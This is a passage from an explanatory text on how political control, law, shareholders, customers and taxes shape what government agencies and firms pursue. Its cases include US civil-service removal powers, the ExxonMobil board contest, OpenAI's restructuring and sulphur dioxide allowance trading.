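Later surveys asked officials how much spending or growth they wanted. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) found that senior US federal executives favoured less spending on most programmes than the public did. Cynthia Bowling, Chung-Lae Cho and Deil Wright (2004) used surveys of the heads of American state agencies from 1964 to 1998 and found that a substantial share wanted no expansion, while others wanted a great deal. Officials may understate how much they want when a researcher asks, but so many would be unlikely to say they didn't want more if budget maximisation were a general law of bureaucracy. Assuming that an agency wants a larger budget is therefore a poor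 guide to what it will do next.

James Q. Wilson thought many agency heads would rather have autonomy than money. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he noted that J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for nearly half a century, kept it out of drug enforcement. A director trying to maximise the FBI's budget would have taken the work, which would have brought more agents and money but also a risk of corruption.

### Agencies whose work nobody can see

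Niskanen's model also assumes that the council can count inspections. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and whether anyone can observe the results.

| | Results are visible | Results are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Work is visible | Production agencies, such as a tax office or a pensions office | Procedural agencies, such as workplace-safety inspectors or an army in peacetime |
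| Work is hard to see | Craft agencies, such as detectives or an army at war | Coping agencies, such as schools, police patrols or embassies |

A pensions office is the easiest kind of agency to steer with targets, because managers can count the claims that clerks process and check whether pensioners received the right amount. In a craft agency, managers can leave staff alone and judge the results, such as whether a bridge stands.

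In a procedural agency, managers can see the work but not its results, so they tend to control the work in detail. A safety inspector's superior knows how many factories the inspector visited and which forms he filled in, but can't easily tell how many accidents he prevented. The inspector therefore has good reason to cite missing handrails, which are easy to document, and to leave a doubtful ventilation system alone. This is the same multitask problem that led the dyer to neglect her fixing.

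Coping agencies are even harder to steer. The head of a police force can't watch officers on patrol or tell how much they affect the crime rate. She learns about their conduct mainly when somebody complains, so she may focus on reducing complaints, which officers can achieve by doing less.

Wilson's types are rough, and one agency can contain several. A tax office can count returns, but it becomes procedural when it tries to judge whether its audits make other people more honest. The types still explain why there is often no good answer to what an agency maximises. A pensions office may come close to maximising the number of correct payments per pound. A school has no comparable quantity to maximise, so any target a politician sets for it will probably be a proxy.

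### Appointments, money and procedure

Elected politicians can change an agency's leaders, its budget or the rules it follows when making decisions. In the United States, presidents fill the top posts. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked the personnel records of nearly two million federal employees between 1997 and 2019 to voter registrations. Political appointees held about 0.24% of the posts and were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats among career civil servants barely changed between administrations.

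Cutting an agency's budget is a less precise way to steer it, because the legislature can't be sure which services the agency will drop, and officials may well choose the ones voters will miss most. Conditions on spending can be more precise. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use its injury-prevention money to advocate or promote gun control. The condition did not mention research, but the agency largely stopped funding research on guns for two decades because its staff guessed that such work would get them into trouble.

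In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that much of the political control people credit to supervision comes from procedure. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect. McCubbins and his colleagues saw two political uses for these requirements, which are usually justified as making decisions fair and well informed. They prevent an agency from presenting Congress with a finished policy, since the affected groups have months to call their representatives. They also let Congress favour particular groups in advance, by deciding who can take part and who has to prove what. The agency then keeps responding to those groups without further instructions from Congress, even as the groups' wishes change.

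Rules about who bears the burden of proof can strongly affect regulation. A drug company has to prove that a new medicine works before selling it. Under a 1976 law, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk and that the agency had chosen the least burdensome remedy. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. Even if the regulators' staff and goals had been the same in both cases, the drug rules would have favoured caution and the chemical rules would have favoured manufacturers.

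### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators have not lost control of agencies, although they rarely seem to check what agencies do and many scholars took this as evidence that they had. They called routine audits and hearings "police patrols", and called complaint procedures, access to records and the right to sue "fire alarms". A legislator who sets up fire alarms can wait until somebody raises a problem. This takes less of her time, and when she responds, she helps a voter who knows about the problem and may thank her for it.

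Suppose the river inspectorate makes 1,000 decisions a year, ten of them bad. A councillor who examines 100 at random will find one bad decision on average. If six of the ten victims complain, along with 20 people who have no case, she can examine those 26 files and find six bad decisions. But if the bad decisions let factories release a poison that nobody can see or taste, no one will complain, and only random checks have any chance of finding them. Relying on complaints also favours organised groups. A factory owner who loses £5,000 to a wrong decision will hire a lawyer, while 5,000 residents who lose £1 each won't.

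An absence of hearings can mean that an agency is behaving well, that the people it harms aren't complaining, or that Congress has stopped caring. McCubbins and Schwartz showed that congressional neglect isn't the only explanation, but they did not show how often people complain to Congress when an agency misbehaves.

### How far output moves

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked inspections, lawsuits, penalties and other activities at seven US regulatory agencies over time to see whether these activities shifted after political events. The agencies regulated areas including nuclear safety, job discrimination and strip mining. Activity responded in all seven, and new appointments had the greatest effect, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations.

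This is good evidence against the idea that agencies ignore elected politicians. It is weaker evidence that appointments themselves make the difference, because a new agency head usually arrives with a new president, a new mood in Congress and companies that expect gentler treatment. A count of penalties also measures the agency's work rather than its results, since penalties may fall because inspectors have stopped looking or because factories have stopped polluting.

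By contrast, Wood's earlier 1988 study of clean-air enforcement found that the EPA's activity fell when Ronald Reagan's administration cut its budget, but recovered while Reagan was still president. Wood concluded that an agency with enough resources and zealous staff can move its output in the opposite direction from what its superiors want. By the test of blocked means, the EPA's staff had a goal of their own.

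Spenkuch and colleagues measured a less open form of resistance among procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and check that contractors deliver them. After a change of president, some of these officers have a boss from their own party and others have a boss from the opposing one. They compared the same officer's contracts under each kind of boss, using about 1.08 million contracts and more than 15,000 officers.

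Contracts cost 18.6% more than planned on average. When the president came from the other party, the overrun was larger by about 1.1% of the contract's initial value, or roughly 6% of the usual overrun, and the probability of any overrun, normally 23.5%, was about one percentage point higher. The effect came mainly from contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8% of the initial value. On a $1 million contract, that is $18,000 on top of the $282,000 overrun expected at this group's average rate. The estimates were the same for the changes from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump.

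Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that agencies gave these officers harder contracts or worse careers. In a separate survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. Lower morale is therefore a better explanation than sabotage, though the contract records can't show what any officer was thinking. The effect is small, and it comes from a job in which party policy matters fairly little. It may be larger among officials who write environmental rules or bring prosecutions.

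### The president's power to dismiss

American presidents have gained much more power over agencies since January 2025. The largest change concerns independent commissions, whose members Congress had protected from dismissal. One of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces competition and consumer law and has five members who serve seven-year terms. The law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities.

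Slaughter sued and lost in the Supreme Court, which decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) by six votes to three on 29 June. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove at will those who exercise it for him. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will removal, citing the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

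In one respect, the practical change is smaller than it sounds. The FTC was one of the seven agencies Wood and Waterman studied, and it responded to appointments while its members were still protected from removal. When Trump took office, he could name a new chair on the first day, and the old chair's departure gave him a seat to fill, which would have produced a Republican majority once the Senate confirmed his nominee. He gained speed and a commission without minority members. But minority members can publish dissents and warn Congress, so removing them also means losing those warnings.

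Trump has also weakened the protection of career officials. In 2025 he revived a plan from his first term and ordered a new category of posts called Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in these posts are employed at will, so an agency can dismiss them without the usual procedure. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) set out the final rule in February. The rule drew 40,500 comments, 94% of them opposed. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, notes that these officials can no longer appeal against dismissal, demotion or suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

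An order of 3 June 2026 moved about 8,000 people into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 first expected. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. The White House budget office, with 518 employees, listed 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, with over 74,000, listed 81. Most of the positions are senior, and many concern internal management, such as hiring, purchasing and budgets, though the CDC's list includes epidemiologists. Bednar suspects that the administration began with the posts it could most easily defend in court and will add others later. Several unions and campaign groups are suing.

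A separate category, Schedule G, dates from July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Schedule G employees as policy staff who will generally leave with the president who appointed them. Schedule G adds appointees from outside, whereas Schedule Policy/Career makes existing officials easier to remove.

Courts have stopped or slowed some of the administration's other attempts. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies received layoff notices. A judge blocked the layoffs, and in a September 2026 settlement the administration agreed to drop the policy behind them, as Common Dreams reported in *'Working People Won'*. *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the administration is still appealing a finding that it wrongfully fired 25,000 probationary workers.

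The administration has gone furthest in what reporters call "Article II" firings, named after the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency. It claims a constitutional power to dismiss career employees regardless of civil service laws. In June 2026 a full appeals court agreed to hear a case about these firings instead of leaving it to three judges, a step that Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, describes as one for the most important cases. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported in October that the federal judge Jesse Furman had ruled such firings unlawful. In December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned commissioners and left the position of lower officials open.

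### Answering to voters and resisting abuse

The case for more presidential control starts from the fact that voters can remove a president but not an official who quietly ignores him. Roberts quoted James Madison's description of a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president on the community. He added that freeing commissioners from the president doesn't make them answer to the public, and may just make them more dependent on Congress. The Office of Personnel Management makes a similar case about career staff. It thinks their protections used to prevent patronage but now shield people who obstruct policy. It points out that the reformers of 1883, who introduced hiring by examination, deliberately left dismissal at will. They reasoned that a manager who can't choose the replacement gains little by firing a competent official for his politics.

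The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Schedule Policy/Career posts remain career jobs with non-partisan hiring, and that agencies will decide on removals without regard to party. This distinguishes the schedule from the old spoils system, in which winning parties gave government jobs to supporters.

Choosing replacements by examination doesn't remove the danger that most worries opponents of dismissal without a reason. A president may want an official to hide a finding, prosecute an enemy or favour a donor. An official who can be dismissed without a reason may comply even if a stranger with excellent exam results would replace her. Spenkuch and colleagues recount that Richard Nixon's White House gave its appointees a manual on pushing out unwanted career officials, which recommended doing it without witnesses. In her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued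 that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

Making officials easy to fire can also make agencies less responsive. A president who wants a policy to work needs to hear when it is failing. Executives at Wells Fargo ignored such warnings for more than a decade, but they did at least receive them. Fewer officials will send warnings if the recipient can fire them immediately.

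The evidence supports both sides to a limited extent. Judging by overruns on procurement contracts, protecting officials who disagree with the president costs about 1% of a contract's value. David Lewis, in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), found that federal programmes run by political appointees received lower performance grades than those run by career managers. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. A change of party brought more turnover among school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Brazilian mayors can replace far more people than Schedule Policy/Career covers, so these results point to a risk in where such a policy could lead but don't predict the effect of covering 8,000 senior officials.

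How much protection an agency needs probably depends on what a president could do with it. Voters frustrated by delay in adopting a new farm policy can still vote at the next election, but a president who orders tax offices to audit opponents may affect that election. This favours stronger protection for prosecutors, tax auditors and statisticians than for people who draft policy, but the administration's argument from Article II would apply to all of them.

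Congress can still set procedural rules for commissions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority to approve any action. But if the president can dismiss the minority and leave their seats empty, the remaining commissioners can easily form a supermajority, so the rule would have to count all the seats, including empty ones. Congress could also take powers back from the agencies, though Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto this.

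The promise to ignore party when removing officials can be tested. Researchers could match the 8,000 names to voter registrations, as Spenkuch and colleagues did, and check whether officials from the other party leave faster than colleagues of the same grade in the same agency. This would miss officials who kept their jobs by staying quiet, so researchers would also need to check whether officials from the other party still put unwelcome advice in writing.

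## How owners, customers and law change what a firm does

Shareholders elect a company's directors, much as voters elect the politicians who oversee an agency, so they have a strong claim to set its goal. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximise profit, and in a 1970 article for the *New York Times Magazine* he used the shareholders' claim to argue that they should. He saw an executive as the shareholders' employee, who should run the business as they wish. He thought they would generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives the company's money to a good cause is spending the shareholders' money, which they could have given away themselves. Lawyers use the term "shareholder primacy" for the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders.

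Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money, since the same people pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken. Friedman's argument works for charity, because a shareholder can give away a dividend as easily as the company can, but it fails when the same act produces both the profit and the damage. The dye works can prevent £80 of harm to the fishery for £30 a day. If it dumps the dye and pays the £30 to its owners, they can't use that money to undo the £80 of harm.

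Friedman would have left the dye to the government. Hart and Zingales have less faith in the political process and think some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. They would let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. They accept that managers might pass off their own interests as ethics, and that shareholders' values may differ so much that voting breaks down, as it did when the three directors of the dye works ranked their budgets. In that case, maximising market value might be the best workable goal.

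### What the law leaves to directors

American courts rarely force directors to maximise profits in the way Friedman recommended. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not overturn a decision directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and with nothing to gain personally. When the drug company Turing raised the price of its medicine Daraprim fifty-fold, its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, claimed that the law of Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, obliged him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have kept the price down and told any shareholder who sued that raising it would be disastrous for the company's reputation, as it proved to be.

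Directors get into legal trouble mainly when they admit to a goal other than shareholder value. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders had said openly that they were protecting the website's public-service culture rather than its value to investors. Directors must also seek the best price once they decide to sell a company for cash. Until then, a board can usually choose to protect a river or ignore it, as long as it can give a business reason.

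### A vote on cleaning up

Shareholders who want a cleaner company therefore have to persuade its directors, replace them or sell. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where some people care about strangers. Each person gives other people's welfare a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. Someone with a weight of 0.01 would give up a dollar if it brought others more than $100.

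Suppose a firm can prevent $50 million of harm by making a change that costs it $30 million, and its shareholders vote on the change. Let *d* be the cost, *h* the harm and *α* the fraction of the firm that a shareholder owns. She votes yes if:

λ[*h* − (1 − *α*)*d*] > *αd*

The right-hand side is her own loss. The left-hand side is her weight times the net gain to everyone else, including the other shareholders, who pay the rest of the cost. For example, a shareholder who owns 0.001% of the firm and has a weight of 0.01 loses $300, while everyone else gains a net $20 million. She values that gain at $200,000, so she votes yes. She would still vote yes with a weight of only 0.00002.

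A shareholder who gives the same weight to others' gains and owns 20% of the firm votes no, because he would lose $6 million and values the $26 million gain to others at only $260,000. He would vote yes only if his weight exceeded 0.23. In this model, large shareholders are the most likely to vote for pollution, although economists often welcome them because they have good reason to monitor managers.

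DuPont faced a real choice of this kind in 1984, when it could incinerate a toxic chemical called PFOA or release it into the Ohio River. It chose to release it. Researchers later estimated from court documents that incineration would have cost $19 million and that the release did $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, and by the formula they would have preferred incineration only if the weight they put on harm to others was above roughly 0.011. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have borne 19 cents of the cost of incineration.

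These results depend heavily on what shareholders feel responsible for. In 2017 Hart and Zingales assumed that a shareholder feels responsible for the harm only in proportion to her holding. The woman with 0.001% would then count $500 of harm, value it at $5 and vote no to save her $300. She would need a weight above 0.6 to vote yes. An experiment by Florian Heeb and colleagues, *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), casts some doubt on the later model. Investors would pay for sustainable investments, but not significantly more for those that did more good. If voters behave the same way, they won't give a $350 million harm much more weight than a small one.

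Someone also has to put the question on the ballot. If that costs $1 million, an investor will pay her share of it, through a fund that campaigns for such votes, only if her weight exceeds 0.05, which is the $1 million divided by the net gain of $20 million. The woman with a weight of 0.01 would support the change but wouldn't pay anyone to propose it. Most shares now belong to pension funds and other institutions, and the managers who cast the votes may not know what their investors want.

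Even if a shareholder gets a firm to stop polluting, a takeover can undo the result. Suppose the firm is worth $1 billion if it pollutes and $970 million if it doesn't. A bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders $980 million and announces that, once he has a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the firm at $975 million. Each small shareholder does best to sell, because her few shares won't decide whether the bid succeeds. The firm then goes back to polluting, and the bidder makes $20 million. Someone who bought a polluting firm to clean it up would lose $30 million. Hart and Zingales call this asymmetry the amoral drift. They think it has weakened in the United States, where boards can now block most bids that a majority of shareholders oppose.

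### Selling and boycotting

Selling shares achieves less than voting, and investors have to care much more about the harm before they will do it. Suppose every firm could prevent $50 million of harm by making a change that costs $30 million. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, nobody sells for ethical reasons if every investor gives the harm a weight below 0.45, which is three-quarters of the cost divided by the harm. An investor who sells gives up the higher profits of polluting firms on her own, whereas a successful vote spreads the cost across all shareholders.

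When a fraction *μ* of investors do refuse to hold shares in polluting firms, the number of firms that become clean, out of a total of *N*, is:

clean firms = *μN* − *μ*(1 − *μ*)*D*

*D* measures how readily other investors buy the shunned shares when their price dips. It is the number of extra firms whose shares investors would buy if the price of each firm fell by the cost of cleaning up. With 100 firms and a *D* of 80, a boycott by a tenth of investors makes about 3 firms clean up, and a boycott by half of them makes 30 do so.

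Other investors seem very ready to buy the shares that ethical investors avoid. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that divestment raises a shunned firm's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company with $1 billion of share capital would have to earn another $44,000 a year. The effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of the American stock market, by the paper's count, and avoid about a quarter of firms. Portfolios of clean and dirty shares also rise and fall together so closely that other investors need little extra return to swap one for the other. Counting ethical investment much more generously raises the effect to only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. To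 move the cost of capital by more than one percentage point, ethical investors would need over 80% of all investable wealth.

Other research points to a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a study in which expected returns were 13 basis points a month higher (about 1.6 percentage points a year) for each standard deviation by which a firm's environmental and social score was worse. But investors may demand higher returns from such firms because they fear fines and new regulations, and those fears would raise the firms' cost of capital even if nobody sold shares on principle. Berk and van Binsbergen avoided some of this difficulty by looking at firms that entered or left a leading index of socially responsible companies, and found that the firms' share prices barely changed.

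Selling shares also gives their votes to people who probably care less. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares to gain votes, or paying for worthwhile projects that profit-seeking investors would turn down.

Customers may have more leverage than investors because products are often harder to substitute for one another than shares are. A 1985 survey of 90 boycotts found that 24 had at least partly achieved their aim. One analysis found that American sales of French wine fell by 26% during the dispute over the Iraq war, though another found no such effect. Boycotters also find it hard to commit to buying from a firm once it has cleaned up, because each of them can save money by going back to a cheaper product from a firm that hasn't.

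Broccardo and colleagues accept that their model leaves out the main way boycotts work, damaging a company's reputation. A campaign makes the news whenever a famous person or institution joins it, while a shareholder vote makes the news at most twice. Publicity can also change how much people care, which the model treats as fixed. But publicity helps bad causes as readily as good ones, and a determined minority can use it to force a change that does more harm than good.

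### Three directors at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned 0.02% of ExxonMobil, put forward four candidates for the oil company's 12-member board. It argued that Exxon needed directors with energy industry experience who could help it adapt, citing years of slowing returns and mounting debt (Fortune, 2021). Exxon's market value had fallen by more than $125 billion under its chief executive, Darren Woods, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*.

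Small investors, who usually support management, held about 40% of Exxon's shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). Engine No. 1 won three board seats because it persuaded the large fund managers. BlackRock, which backed three of the candidates, owned 6.7% of Exxon, more than 300 times Engine No. 1's stake. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil loses third board seat to activist* (2021) names the winners as Gregory Goff, from the refining industry; Kaisa Hietala, a renewables expert; and Alexander Karsner, a former assistant secretary of energy.

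Engine No. 1 replaced a quarter of Exxon's board despite owning a tiny share of the company. Its win isn't evidence that investors will give up profit to prevent harm, because it had told them that its directors would make Exxon more profitable.

Later in 2021, Exxon announced plans for 2030 that included cutting its greenhouse gas intensity by 20 to 30% from 2016 levels. ExxonMobil (2026) still lists these plans. Intensity means emissions per unit of output, so a company that cuts it by a quarter while producing a third more emits as much as before. The plans also leave out emissions from the fuel that customers burn, which make up most of the emissions from oil.

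Exxon has since expanded in oil and gas. In 2024 it bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texan oil producer, for about $60 billion, and in December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon investment for the rest of the decade by a third. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, ExxonMobil (2026) reported record production in Guyana, and Woods credited a strategy it had followed since 2018, three years before the vote. He has an obvious interest in describing it that way, but Chevron, whose board faced no such contest, also adopted intensity targets in 2021 and later bought a large rival. Oil prices and the opportunities open to American oil companies probably explain more of what Exxon did than the three directors do.

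Exxon also made another such defeat less likely. Since September 2025 it has let small shareholders sign a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. They can cancel or override it at any meeting, but the programme offers no standing instruction to vote any other way. By March 2026 more than 100,000 people with over 3% of the shares had joined, according to Wilson (2026), in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*. Three-quarters of small shareholders have historically not voted, so the programme could grow into a large bloc. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *ExxonMobil*, reports that the number of shareholder proposals at Exxon's annual meeting peaked at 13 in 2023 and fell to none in 2025. In between, Exxon sued two investors over a climate proposal, which they then withdrew.

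Investors who campaign together also face a greater legal risk. On 7 October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, published a report on Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that had pressed Exxon over its emissions. The SEC brought no case but warned that investors who coordinate their votes through an intermediary may legally count as a group and so have to file longer and more frequent disclosures. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier the SEC had proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put certain shareholder proposals on their ballots. BlackRock and State Street had largely left the coalition in early 2024, according to Reuters' *US-Börsenaufsicht warnt Blackrock und Co vor zu viel Klima-Aktivismus*. Mika Morse, a former SEC adviser,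 says in Inside Climate News' *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026) that fear of investigation is inhibiting investors.

Voice still works well for investors who want money. According to Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026), mergers and acquisitions accounted for 58% of activist investors' demands in the third quarter of 2026. Activists won 85 seats on American boards in that year's season of annual meetings, and companies conceded 84 of them without a contested vote. Some evidence suggests that environmental campaigns also reduce pollution. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, which used data from individual plants and found that firms cut toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after activist investors targeted them with shareholder proposals.

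### New statements of purpose

A company can announce a new goal instead of changing its directors. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who signed it committed themselves to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

To check whether the companies had changed their goals, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked them who had approved the decision to sign (*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, 2020). Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it. A board would normally expect to approve a change in the company's goal, so the executives probably didn't think they were making one.

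In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the governance documents of more than 100 of the companies. Those that had updated their guidelines since 2019 had generally not raised the status of other stakeholders, and most reaffirmed shareholder primacy. The companies also kept paying their directors largely in shares. When shareholders asked how the companies were carrying out the statement, most companies answered that it required no changes.

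In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied more than 100 sales of companies to private-equity buyers in states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. They found that directors had negotiated good terms for shareholders and often for executives, but had obtained very little protection for employees who might lose their jobs. Letting directors consider other groups made little difference when shareholders chose the directors and shares made up much of the directors' pay.

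### Purpose in a company's legal form

A benefit corporation goes further by making a public purpose part of its legal duties. In Delaware, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. If the dye works took this form, its directors could install the filter and say openly that they did it to protect the fish.

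The directors would have less to fear if they did nothing. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The fishermen couldn't sue unless they had bought a stake. Hart and Zingales were sceptical of benefit corporations from the start, since courts already find it hard to hold ordinary directors to the simpler standard of shareholder value. A majority of shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one. So the form protects directors who want to pursue the purpose but puts little pressure on those who don't.

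OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer control. After former employees and others objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

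The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the cap on returns. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Under conditions agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

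On paper, this structure is much stronger than an ordinary benefit corporation, because the foundation doesn't need to win a shareholder vote or a lawsuit. But when it began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The company also depends on investors to fund its enormous spending on computing, and new directors would still need that money.

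The dispute over OpenAI's purpose has continued in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable mission he had helped fund. OpenAI denied this and accused him of trying to hold back a rival. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that a jury should hear the case. A donor like Musk has to show that his gift came with enforceable terms, because enforcing a charity's purpose is normally the job of state attorneys general. Members of the public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, usually can't sue at all.

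### A tax on the same firm

A government can change a firm's payoffs without changing its goal. Suppose it imposes a tax equal to the full $50 million of harm on the firm that refused to clean up. Making the $30 million change would then save the firm $20 million. The man with 20% of the shares would gain $4 million by voting for the change, and even shareholders who care about nobody else would want the firm to clean up.

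The government has to estimate the harm, but it doesn't need to know what cleaning up costs. If the change cost $70 million, the firm would pay the tax and continue to pollute, which would be the better outcome because the change would cost more than the harm. Shareholders voting on the change need both figures, and the managers who could tell them may prefer not to. The tax fails if the government gets the harm badly wrong. If it estimated the harm at $20 million, the firm would pay the tax and pollute, even though the change was worth making.

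In 1990 Congress capped power stations' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and created allowances that each permitted one ton. A company that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances. One that emitted more than its allowances covered had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton. The scheme started with the dirtiest plants in 1995 and covered nearly all large ones from 2000.

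Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired stations generated 25% more electricity. Nearly every company complied. Their managers had to consider the price of an allowance, but they didn't have to care about lakes and forests.

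The savings from trading are less certain. Cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable in the Midwest, so some plants would have cut their emissions anyway. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), Curtis Carlson and colleagues estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emission limit. They also estimated that companies had missed most of the possible gains in the first two years, even though emissions had a clear price.

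Under allowance trading, a ton of sulphur dioxide cost a company the same wherever it was emitted, but it did much more damage upwind of a city than upwind of a desert. In *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), Ron Chan and colleagues compared emissions in 2002 with what they would have been if each plant had used only its own allowances. Trading had moved emissions towards places where they harmed more people, which added about $2.4 billion in health damage. It had saved companies only about $200 million compared with a uniform limit. The programme as a whole still prevented far more harm than it cost, but companies had responded to the proxy Congress gave them, tons emitted, rather than to the harm those tons did.

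### Lobbying against the rule

A proposed tax that gives a firm a strong incentive to clean up also gives it a strong incentive to lobby against the tax. The firm would respond to the $50 million tax by cleaning up for $30 million, so each percentage point that lobbying takes off the chance of the tax becoming law is worth $300,000 to it. A firm that only satisfices may not bother to lobby, but one that is good at maximising profit will buy whichever is cheaper, lobbyists or filters.

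In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying only slightly changed the chances of federal energy bills in 2007 and 2008. So much money was at stake, however, that the average return on lobbying spending was over 130%. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, which passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), they estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, and that firms expecting to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. Both estimates depend on the researchers' models, because nobody can observe what would have happened without lobbying.

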